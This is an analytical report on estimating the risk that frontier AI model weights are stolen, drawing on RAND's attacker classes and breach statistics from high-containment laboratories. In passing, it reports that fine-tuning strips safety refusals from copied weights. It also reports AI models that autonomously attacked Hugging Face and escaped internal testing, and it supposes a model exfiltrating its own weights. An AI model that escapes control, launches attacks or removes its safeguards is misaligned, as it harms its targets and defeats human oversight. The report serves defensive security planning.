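# How often maximum-security sites are breached, and what that implies for protecting AI model weights

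## Model weights, security levels and the use of past breaches

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so the companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, have good reason to guard the weights. The AI industry's short history makes it hard to judge how likely a theft is over the next few years. Biological laboratories, nuclear facilities and secret government programmes have guarded dangerous things for decades, and some of their failures are on record. An analyst can count those failures, divide by the time at risk, and use the result as a starting estimate for AI.

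### What a thief gains from the file

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of connected nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of one such connection. During training, an algorithm runs vast amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The model's abilities after training, such as translating a letter or finding a flaw in software, depend on the resulting weights.

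Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Besides the weights, a thief would need suitable chips and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights. The thief would not need to collect training data, hire researchers or pay for the training run.

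The thief would also escape most of the developer's safeguards. A company that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, block certain requests and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a copy running on somebody else's machines. Refusals trained into the weights are copied along with them, but a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The nonprofit Palisade Research did this for a few hundred dollars to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, according to its director's 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Llama 2 was weak by present standards, and developers have since tried to make trained-in refusals harder to remove. Attackers can still disable them by retraining a model on harmful examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer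 also can't recall a copy once others have stored it.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, discussed whether a stolen model stays valuable when newer ones replace it so quickly. He thought it would lose value for a country trying to keep up economically, though it might still save that country years. But it would remain just as useful, in his view, to someone who wanted to do a particular harm that the model makes possible, even if better models existed elsewhere.

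Several kinds of people might therefore want the file. Criminals could use a capable model for fraud or hacking without being monitored. A disaffected employee might take the file for money, out of conviction or under threat. Rival developers would save the cost of training, and they already show interest in American models. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. RAND includes distillation among the ways to steal a model, but the distiller never holds the original weights, so it does not count as weight theft here.

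States have the most resources for stealing model weights. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarised a Financial Times investigation of spying on technology companies and quoted the filing that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, made before its stock-market listing. In the filing, Anthropic stated that people had sought jobs with it under false identities, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after hiring. Companies disclose even remote risks in such filings, so the warning about pressure is weak evidence that it has happened. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes past events.

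### RAND's attackers and security levels

Discussions of how well a developer guards its weights usually start from RAND's study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched the literature for attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence of its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for unpublicized cases.

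The result was 38 vectors in nine categories. Four of the categories are familiar from ordinary computer security:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the file

The other five are attacks specific to AI, hard-to-get access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), unauthorised physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and placing a spy on the staff. The full list ranges from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. A real operation would usually combine several vectors, and strong defences against one do little to make up for weak defences against another.

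RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended this framework to the protection of research ideas and reprinted the original definitions. The table condenses those definitions.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
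| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
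| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. That figure is plausible, because RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

Each security level (SL) answers to one class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

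- **SL1** should withstand amateurs and untargeted attacks, using ordinary good practice such as a second login step.
- **SL2** should withstand most professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity, and it keeps the weights on servers and off employees' own devices.
- **SL3** should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, partly by letting staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.
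- **SL4** should withstand most standard operations by leading state groups, with limits built into the hardware on how fast data can leave.
- **SL5** should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, with the stored weights on a completely isolated network.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build dedicated SL5 facilities for running trained models. These would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, which rules out much ordinary commercial use. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

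The security levels describe defences and the attackers those defences should stop, not the probability of a breach. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but RAND attaches no number to "likely". For SL5, RAND makes the weaker statement that one could plausibly claim such a system thwarts most top-priority operations. The experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

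RAND scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for feasibility. The scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, not counts of attempts and successes, about whether a single operation would succeed at one step, usually against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND points out that many attempts would have a higher overall chance of success than one.

### Base rates, priors and reference classes

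Turning a description of defences into a probability requires a rate, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. In his interview, Nevo imagined a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. If the 50 act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the file is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a leak. With 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance of a leak drops to about 5%. The 98% is an assumption, and Nevo attached no period of time to it. Records of how often vetted people have betrayed a trust might help in choosing a figure, since intuition can't settle it.

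A bicycle example shows how such records enter an estimate. Suppose a cyclist wants to know the chance that her bicycle will be stolen within a year if she keeps it at the station rack. Last year, 200 people kept bicycles there for the whole year, and thieves took ten. The base rate, which is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure, is ten thefts in 200 bicycle-years, or 5% a year. That 5% is also her prior, the probability she assigns before considering evidence specific to her own bicycle. She should then lower her estimate if she has a strong lock and raise it if the frame is expensive. The bicycles in that rack are her reference class, the set of past cases she treats as comparable. She could have chosen all the bicycles in the city, or only expensive ones, and got a different prior, and the calculation can't establish which class is right.

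The most obvious reference class for model weights is other model weights, but it contains almost no cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Both can be true because a leak need not be a theft, but either way there are far too few cases to estimate a rate.

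High-security biological laboratories, nuclear sites and secret government programmes are reasonable candidates to fill the gap. A failure at any of them can have grave consequences, so their owners have spent heavily on prevention. A frontier developer that took its position seriously would be in a similar situation. These sites and programmes have records going back decades, and they vet the people they give access to. Some of them, especially secret programmes, have had to hold out against foreign intelligence services, the attackers that RAND's upper security levels are designed to resist. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information held in special compartments, which is among the strictest categories in the American system. The breach rate for such information is therefore close to being evidence about one component of SL5.

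Each of these fields only partly resembles the protection of model weights. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses has to prevent accidents, such as a torn glove, as well as theft, and nuclear material is heavy and radioactive, unlike a file. Secret documents resemble a file much more closely, although a spy can memorise a secret but not terabytes of weights. Averaging the fields' figures into a base rate for AI would be a mistake. It makes more sense to keep them separate until it is clear which part of the problem each field resembles.

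RAND notes that American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme and American nuclear power plants have all suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. These cases show that such places can be breached, but not how often. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agencies and plants went without a breach, and for how many years.

The record of known breaches is incomplete. A company may not notice that someone has copied a file, because it still has the original. Many of RAND's national security interviewees reported that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would understate the threat. A count of recorded breaches is best treated as a minimum until it is corrected for undetected ones.

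### Sorting breaches by cause

A breach is any event in which a guarded thing leaves the control meant to hold it or is exposed outside that control. Breaches have different causes, and the rate for one cause may apply to AI even if the rate for another does not. In an insider breach, a person with authorised access knowingly takes, discloses or damages the guarded thing. An external breach is a deliberate breach by someone without authorised access. An accidental breach is one that nobody intended.

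RAND's attacker classes cannot be used for this sorting. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because a robust defence against either costs about the same. It has no class for accidents, and lists a wrongly configured system or a forgotten copy only as an opening for an attacker.

Real cases often mix causes. The rule is to code a breach by the act without which it would not have happened, and to note the second cause beside it. If a foreign service bribes an engineer to copy a file, the case is an insider breach with an external second cause, because the file gets out through the engineer's decision to use authorised access. If a spy drops an infected USB stick in a car park and an employee innocently plugs it in, the case is an external breach with carelessness as the second cause, because without the spy the employee would have plugged in a harmless stick.

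Strictly speaking, both acts were necessary in each example, so applying the rule takes judgement about which act turned an ordinary situation into a breach. Careful people will sometimes disagree, and noting the second cause lets anyone who would have decided differently redo the count.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the event as a case of models escaping internal testing. Such cases also fit the three definitions poorly, because the definitions assume that people do the taking. If a model copied its own weights out of a company without anyone having set it to do so, this would count as an accidental breach, with the model's action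 noted as the second cause.

The question is how likely someone is to steal a frontier model's weights from its developer within one, three and five years. An accidental exposure becomes a theft only when somebody takes a copy, so the total number of breaches in a field will usually be larger than the number that matter most for AI.

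## Turning a count of breaches into a yearly rate

A field can have many breaches and few thefts, so an analyst has to decide which events to count before calculating a rate. The following example uses an invented register covering ten years at 20 laboratories that store dangerous samples.

### Choosing the event

Security records mix trivial events with serious ones. A severity scale separates them, with each event recorded once, at the highest level it reached.

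| Rung | In a laboratory | With model weights | Entries in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A worker finds a freezer unlocked, with nothing disturbed | An attacker has a password, but the second login step stops him | 120 |
| Internal exposure | A sample spills outside its cabinet but stays in the building | The file sits on an internal server that too many employees can read | 30 |
| Loss from inventory | A stocktake comes up short and nobody can explain why | Logs show that a copy left storage, and nobody knows where it went | 8 |
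| Theft | Someone deliberately takes samples away | Someone deliberately takes a copy out of the company | 2 |
| Theft with consequences | The thief uses or sells the samples | The thief runs or sells the model | 0 |

("Exposure" on this ladder has its ordinary laboratory meaning. Everywhere else it means the number that the count is divided by.)

Twenty laboratories watched for ten years make 200 site-years. The register therefore records 0.6 near misses and 0.01 thefts per site-year, a sixtyfold difference. Someone could quote it accurately either to alarm people or to reassure them.

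Less serious events are more common, so their rates can be estimated more precisely. With 120 near misses, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.50 to 0.72 per site-year. With two thefts, it runs from 0.12% to 3.6% a year, a thirtyfold range. The ratio of one theft to every 60 near misses can be applied elsewhere only if near misses and thefts have the same causes, and most near misses are accidents. Near-miss counts also depend on how willing staff are to report, so a laboratory that encourages reporting may record twice as many while becoming safer.

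For model weights, the event of interest is theft. If a field has too few thefts to estimate a rate, an analyst can count less serious breaches (losses or internal exposures) instead, but should label the resulting figure as a rate of those events.

### Choosing the exposure

The divisor has to include the quiet laboratories as well as those with incidents. It can also take several forms. If each laboratory gives 300 people access, the register covers 60,000 person-years. If the 20 laboratories belong to four national programmes, it covers 40 programme-years. The same two thefts then give three rates:

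- 1% per site-year, the chance that a particular laboratory suffers a theft
- 1 in 30,000 per person-year, the chance that a particular employee is behind one (if both thieves were employees)
- 5% per programme-year, the chance that a country has a theft somewhere in its programme

A rate per site and a rate per person can fit the same past breaches but give different estimates for a new site. For a laboratory that gives 1,500 people access, the rate per site implies a 1% risk of a breach each year, and the rate per person implies 5%. If the danger comes from employees, the rate per person is the better guide, because five times as many people could steal something as at the average site in the data. The number of staff matters much less if the danger comes from burglars. Choosing between the rates therefore requires an assumption about what causes breaches, which is one reason to sort breaches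 by cause before calculating a rate.

The start date also needs care, because records often begin with the disaster that prompted people to keep them. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) discusses this problem using pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. The earliest on its list is the Antonine Plague of the second century, and nobody knows how long the world had gone without such a pandemic before then. The paper recommends leaving the first event out of the count whenever the period is defined to start with it, since such a period was bound to contain it. If a theft had prompted the 20 laboratories to set up their register, the count would drop from two thefts to one and the rate would halve.

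### From a rate to a probability

The hazard λ is the number of events divided by the exposure. For thefts, λ = 2/200 = 0.01 per site-year. To get from there to the chance of at least one theft in T years, the usual model is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. The probability of exactly k events in T years is then

P(k) = exp(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

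With k = 0 this reduces to exp(−λT), the chance of getting through the whole period untouched. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−λT)

The exponential comes from dividing the period into many short slices. With n slices, each has a breach risk of λT/n, and the chance of no breach in any of them is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get shorter.

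At λ = 0.01, the chance of a theft is 1.0% over one year, 3.0% over three, 4.9% over five and 9.5% over ten. Multiplying the rate by the number of years gives nearly the same answers here, but it fails when the rate is high. Near misses occur at a rate of 0.6 a year, so multiplication gives a 120% chance of at least one within two years, while the formula gives 70%.

The calculations above use only recorded breaches. Dividing λ by the detection fraction, the share of breaches that someone discovers and records, corrects for the unrecorded ones.

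### When the count is zero

The register has no theft with consequences, but a count of 0/200 doesn't show that the risk is zero. Surgeons face the same difficulty with new operations, because a complication missing from a series of patients may still happen to a later one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three for such cases. If none of n patients has had the complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

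For 0 events in 200 site-years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/200, or 1.5% a year. If the rate is λ per site-year, the chance of no events in 200 site-years is exp(−200λ), which falls to 5% when 200λ is about 3.

People easily mistake this limit for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three still gives the new agent a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, because so few patients have received it.

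An estimate requires a prior for λ. The convenient choice is a gamma distribution, whose two numbers work like an imaginary record of *a* events in *b* site-years. After k real events in E real site-years, the two records simply add up, and the mean estimate is

λ = (a + k) / (b + E)

This is the gamma-Poisson model. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with no particular information, sets a = 0.5 and b = 0. With zero events in 200 site-years, the estimated rate is 0.5/200, or 0.25% a year. That gives about a 2.5% chance of a breach over ten years, compared with about 14% using the rule-of-three limit. The two figures differ, despite using the same record, because the 14% is based on the highest rate reasonably consistent with zero events, while the 2.5% is based on an average of all possible rates, weighted by the prior and the record.

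Strictly, a forecast should also allow for the uncertainty about λ. The chance of at least one event in T years is then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 + T/(b + E))^−(a + k)

With 200 site-years behind it this gives 2.4%, so the refinement hardly matters. It matters when the record is short.

The half-event in the Jeffreys prior is open to question, because other priors that statisticians regard as equally neutral give different answers. The oldest is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S successes in N trials. Sevilla and Erdil show that when time has no natural trials, the rule's answer depends on how time is divided. If a region has gone a decade without an earthquake, treating the decade as one trial gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 52%. Their replacement is the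 forecast formula above with a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 50% whatever the unit of time. For the laboratories, it gives a mean rate of 0.5% a year and a ten-year chance of 4.8%, double the Jeffreys figures. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula makes low rates artificially unlikely, so it is a poor guide when an event is probably rare and the record is short.

The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many events, since adding a half to 120 near misses barely changes the total, but with no events the prior supplies the whole numerator. Winkler and colleagues conclude that so-called noninformative priors aren't really noninformative in this case, and that the analyst should use real knowledge instead. For the contrast agent, they start from the old agent's 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients with no events, the mean estimate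 is 0.022%. That estimate is only as good as the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one. An analyst who applies a rate from one field to another makes the same kind of assumption, and the resemblance is usually weaker.

Whether reporting the upper limit is the safer course depends on how the number is used next. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the upper limit on the test's false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000, and at that rate the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With their own mean estimate of 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3%, so using the upper limit made the disorder look less likely.

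*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining rule-of-three limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies. If an analyst splits a record of 200 site-years without a breach into insider, external and accidental causes, each cause gets a limit of 1.5% a year. The three limits add up to 4.5%, though the limit for the undivided record is only 1.5%. The Jeffreys prior has the same problem, because it adds half an event for each category, which raises the total from 0.25% to 0.75%. It is better to estimate the total first and then divide it among the causes.

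### When the rate is not constant

Using a single λ assumes that the rate is the same for every site-year. Suppose ten of the laboratories are well guarded and ten poorly guarded, and we count losses and thefts together.

| Laboratories | Losses and thefts | Site-years | Yearly rate | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well guarded | 1 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| Poorly guarded | 9 | 100 | 9% | 59% |
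| All 20 pooled | 10 | 200 | 5% | 39% |

No laboratory in the table has a rate of 5%. The pooled figure overstates the ten-year risk fourfold for a well-guarded laboratory. It is also slightly too high for a laboratory picked at random, whose ten-year risk is the average of 10% and 59%, or about 34%.

An outsider who doesn't know whether a laboratory is well or poorly guarded can learn something from its history. If she first thinks the two equally likely, ten years without an incident lower the chance that it is poorly guarded to 31%. Her estimate of its incident rate falls from 5% to 3.5% a year, even though its security hasn't changed. For the same reason, the rate in a mixed group can appear to fall over time as the weak sites drop out of the record.

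Clustering also distorts the count. Suppose six of the nine incidents at the poorly guarded laboratories came from one botched freezer move, which the register lists as six losses. They should count as one episode when estimating the chance of at least one incident. The rate for that group then drops from 9% to 4%, and the ten-year chance from 59% to 33%. Clusters can also span several sites. If all 20 laboratories buy the same faulty lock, a burglar who discovers the fault can rob several of them in a month, so 200 site-years provide much less evidence than they would if the sites' risks were independent.

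Defences and attackers also change over time. Replacing λT in the formula with the sum of the yearly hazards accounts for this. If a laboratory's hazard starts at 5% a year and falls by a fifth each year, the sum over five years is 0.168, which gives a 15% chance of an incident. The chance would be 22% if the hazard stayed at 5%. The trend is hard to know, however. Using only recent years gives data that better resemble the present, but it discards some of the few events on record.

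Thieves, unlike accidents, choose their targets. Some look for the weakest site, so a laboratory that buys better locks may send the thief to a neighbour, which lowers its own risk but leaves the rate for the whole field unchanged. Other thieves want the most valuable thing. Suppose both thefts in the register struck the laboratory with the most prized samples. The pooled rate is still 1% a year, but that laboratory's rate is two thefts in ten years, or 20% a year. This comparison is fair only if the analyst ranked the laboratories by value before looking at where the thefts occurred, rather than picking out this one because it was robbed. A frontier model's weights are among the most valuable files anyone could steal, so an average over ordinary targets is likely to be too low for them.

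For deliberate breaches, we can write λ as the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Four attempts a year at 5% each give λ = 0.2. If the attempts triple and the defences stay the same, λ triples too. We would need an attempt rate to calculate a hazard from RAND's feasibility scores.

### Choosing among reference classes

Splitting the laboratories into more similar groups seems to make the estimate more accurate, but every split leaves fewer events to count in each group. Eventually each group contains a single laboratory, with ten years of data and usually no thefts. Philosophers call the difficulty of picking the right group the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, trace it to the limits of data, because a finite record yields averages over groups but never the probability for one individual.

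One response is to treat a probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency in some group. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller argued for this in medicine, where a doctor has to judge the risk to one patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real issue, because the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should settle what to believe. That seems right for model weights too. An analyst who calls 5% her degree of belief still has to explain why she started from nuclear plants rather than banks.

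Roth and Tolbert argue that purely statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem across many simultaneous predictions, but can't solve it for one individual. An insurer with a million policies can check its forecasts against outcomes, group by group, and correct them for the groups where they fail. Someone estimating the risk for a handful of AI developers, with almost no known thefts, has no such feedback.

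Studying only the developer's defences, without reference classes, could make the estimate too optimistic. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who reason only from the details of their own case tend to underestimate costs, delays and risks. Forecasters therefore often start from past cases, even when the fit is poor, and then adjust. When several reference classes are defensible, they can give each a weight and report the spread.

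Consider a new laboratory that is well guarded and holds samples as prized as those the thieves took. The chance of a theft within five years, using the Jeffreys prior and the forecast formula, depends on the class:

- the ten well-guarded laboratories, with no thefts in 100 site-years: 2.4%
- all 20 laboratories, with two thefts in 200 site-years: 6%
- the robbed laboratory alone, with two thefts in ten site-years: 64%

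The robbed laboratory was one of the poorly guarded ones, so we can't tell from its record whether the thieves chose it for its samples or for its weak security. An analyst who thinks weak security mattered more might give the three classes weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, which makes the weighted five-year chance 16%. This figure averages the five-year chances, not the yearly rates. Averaging the rates first and then converting would give about 25%, which is too high because it treats the new laboratory as having a middling rate, when it actually has one of three very different rates and we don't know which.

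Nearly 13 of the 16 percentage points come from the robbed laboratory, the class with the least weight and the least data. If she moves five points of weight from it to each of the other two classes, the answer falls to 10%. A reader who sees only "16%" can't tell that it depends heavily on a single laboratory and a debatable weight. The range from 2.4% to 64% makes this visible, and it also shows that the next step is to investigate why the thieves chose that laboratory.

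## High-containment laboratories: exposures, escapes and thefts

American laboratories that work with dangerous microbes report their mishaps to a real register much like the invented one. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories handle microbes that can kill people who inhale them, so staff work mostly in ventilated cabinets, in rooms with restricted entry and inward airflow. Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level, is for the most dangerous microbes, often ones with no vaccine or treatment. Staff there wear sealed suits with their own air supply or reach into closed cabinets through built-in gloves.

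### What counts as a theft, a loss or a release

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates "select agents", microbes and toxins that could severely harm people, animals or plants, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and the poison ricin. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) run the programme. Organisations must register to keep or use select agents, and the FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. Most registered organisations, which the programme calls entities, are universities or government bodies, and one entity can have several laboratories.

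Anyone who holds a select agent must report a theft, loss or release immediately. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021) gives the definitions, which come from federal regulations (42 CFR 73.19 and two parallel agricultural rules):

- A theft is the unlawful taking of a select agent.
- A loss is a failure to account for one.
- A release is an event that exposes a worker, or that lets the agent past the primary barriers of the containment area, such as a safety cabinet.

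"Release" is much broader here than in ordinary speech because it includes exposure, which covers any "reasonably anticipated" contact with the skin, eyes or lungs that may result from a person's job. For example, a needle through a glove can be a release even if the worker stays healthy. Most releases therefore belong on the internal-exposure rung of the severity scale. Below, "escape" means that a microbe reaches people or animals outside the laboratory.

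### The reports for 2024

At the end of 2024, the programme had 230 registered entities and 8,902 people with approved access. The entities included 181 with approval for BSL-3 work and eight with approval for BSL-4. During the year the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. No release made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory.

Registered entities sent 83 of the 273 release reports. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, mainly diagnostic ones. A technician there may open a sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contains a select agent. The *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2019), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), attributes all 127 releases at unregistered laboratories in 2018 to work outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. These laboratories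 were not trying to guard a dangerous microbe, so they are a poor comparison for a company that guards its model.

The Federal Select Agent Program told the FBI about all nine losses, which sound more like thefts, but concluded that no material had gone missing in eight of them. In those eight cases, staff had used or destroyed material without updating the inventory, or had made some other mistake in the records. In the ninth, the entity recovered its missing material.

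Such conclusions often rest on inference, because investigators can't examine a vial that has been destroyed. The reports to Congress for 2003 to 2015, which CDC (2017) released, describe several examples. In three early cases, entities couldn't account for infected mice. Investigators believed that other mice had eaten them, or that staff had sterilised them by mistake along with the bedding. In 2013, an entity lost a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. The entity's police and the FBI found no criminal intent, but nobody found the vial, and it remained a confirmed loss.

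Inventories can also omit material that a laboratory holds. In 2024 the programme notified the FBI of two discoveries of select agents that were outside registered rooms or missing from the inventory. A thief could take an unlisted vial without creating a shortfall. The remaining three notifications that year concerned a trespasser who didn't enter registered space, a former employee associated with a loss, and a suspected phishing email. These three are the only entries that look at all like attempts to get in or take something, and none became a reported theft.

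### Two rates from one register

The 230 registered entities had 83 releases, or about 0.36 per entity-year. This rate excludes the other 190 of the 273 releases, which happened elsewhere. If releases were independent and equally likely at every entity, each entity would have about a 30% chance of at least one in a year. Large entities with many laboratories probably account for a disproportionate number of releases.

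No thefts were reported in 230 entity-years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/230, or about 1.3% per entity-year. The Jeffreys estimate is 0.5/230, or about 0.2%. The register's figure of 0.36 per entity-year is an estimated rate of accidents, rather than an upper limit on thefts, and is based on 83 events.

Confusing the two would badly distort a forecast. Over five years, an annual rate of 0.36 implies an 84% chance of at least one event, while an annual rate of 1.3% implies about 6%. The claim that "high-security laboratories have a breach every three years" would be roughly right about releases, but a developer would learn almost nothing about theft from it.

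### The record since 2003

The programme's reporting rules took effect in February 2003. The table combines the programme's annual reports with the departments' reports to Congress and leaves out 2019 and 2022. The last column includes infected animals.

| Period | Reports of loss | Reports of release | Reports of release per year | Confirmed thefts | Releases with a confirmed infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
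| Feb 2003–2006 | 28 | 46 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 2007–2010 | 64 | 607 | 152 | 0 | 7 |
| 2011–2014 | 51 | 857 | 214 | 0 | 6 |
| 2015–2018 | 38 | 859 | 215 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020, 2021, 2023, 2024 | 38 | 823 | 206 | 0 | At least 2 |

Reported releases rose more than twelvefold between the first two periods, but confirmed infections hardly changed. Changes in reporting may explain this. Yearly reports to CDC grew from 16 to 269 between 2004 and 2010, probably because of outreach and clearer guidance about what to report, according to a CDC study summarised in CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). The early figures therefore greatly understate how often releases occurred, and even the later ones exclude whatever staff did not notice or report.

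Unregistered laboratories accounted for most of the recent increase in releases. Total releases rose from 158 in 2020 to 273 in 2024. Those at unregistered laboratories rose from 89 to 190, while those at registered entities rose only from 69 to 83.

The definitions of "release" and "loss" also changed. In the reports for 2009 to 2011, a "confirmed" release of a human pathogen was one that made somebody ill, so 2009 had one confirmed release and 196 potential ones. Later reports call nearly all such events releases. Confirmed losses were also rare at first, with one in 2007, when a courier apparently damaged a package and threw it away, and two in 2013. From 2014 the reports counted every failure to account for material as a loss, even when the cause was a clerical error. Joining the two series without adjusting for this would show a false jump in losses.

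Infection counts depend less on definitions. The CDC study found 11 laboratory infections between 2004 and 2010, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. With about 10,000 approved workers a year, that is 1.6 infections per 10,000 worker-years. The study also found one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments.

The register doesn't give separate release rates for BSL-3 and BSL-4, but the US Army's infectious disease institute, USAMRIID, published separate figures for possible exposures in 2010. Staff entered its BSL-3 laboratories 40,631 times and had 15 possible exposures, or one per 2,700 entries. They entered its BSL-4 laboratories 11,011 times and had three possible exposures, or one per 3,700 entries. With only three at BSL-4, the difference could easily be chance. In 2011 the incident rate at BSL-4 rose nearly fivefold, from 0.054% to 0.261% of entries, because the institute had begun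 to record pinholes and small tears in the outer gloves, but possible exposures there fell from three to one.

The table's roughly 20 years without a confirmed theft are more informative than 2024 alone. The number of registered entities was 263 in 2017, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and 233 in 2021. Using 230 for every year gives about 4,600 entity-years, which lowers the upper limit on the rate of theft from 1.3% to 0.065% a year.

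That limit is for entities that averaged only about 39 people with approved access in 2024. Insider risk is better measured per person. The record covers about 9,000 people a year for 20 years, or 180,000 person-years, which gives an upper limit of 1 theft per 60,000 person-years. For an organisation that gives 1,000 people access, the upper limit is 1.7% a year, about 26 times the limit per entity.

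The absence of thefts also depends on what the rules cover. The Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2017 mentions a suspected forced entry and theft of a toxin, which did not count because the amount was below the threshold for regulation. The FBI was still investigating when the report came out. A year earlier, the programme had referred a company to HHS investigators for sending a select toxin to an unregistered entity without permission. This was a breach, but not a theft or loss under the programme's definitions.

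In July 2026, the latest annual report on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page was still the 2024 report, published in September 2025. The page had a 2025 summary of how quickly inspectors issued their reports, but no 2025 counts of thefts, losses or releases.

### Canada and the worldwide compilations

Canada has a separate register of laboratory exposures. Since December 2015, holders of licences for human pathogens and toxins have had to report them to the Public Health Agency of Canada. In its surveillance report for 2020, the agency counted 42 exposure incidents affecting 57 people, or 4.2 per 100 licences. That rate, about 0.04 per licence-year, is roughly a ninth of the American release rate.

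Canadian laboratories are not necessarily nine times safer. Many of the Canadian licences cover hospitals and universities that work with common microbes such as *Salmonella*, while the American register covers only select agents. The American figure also includes releases that exposed nobody, and 2020 was an unusual year for laboratories everywhere. The comparison mostly shows how much a rate depends on the list of microbes and the unit of exposure, even when reporting is compulsory in both countries.

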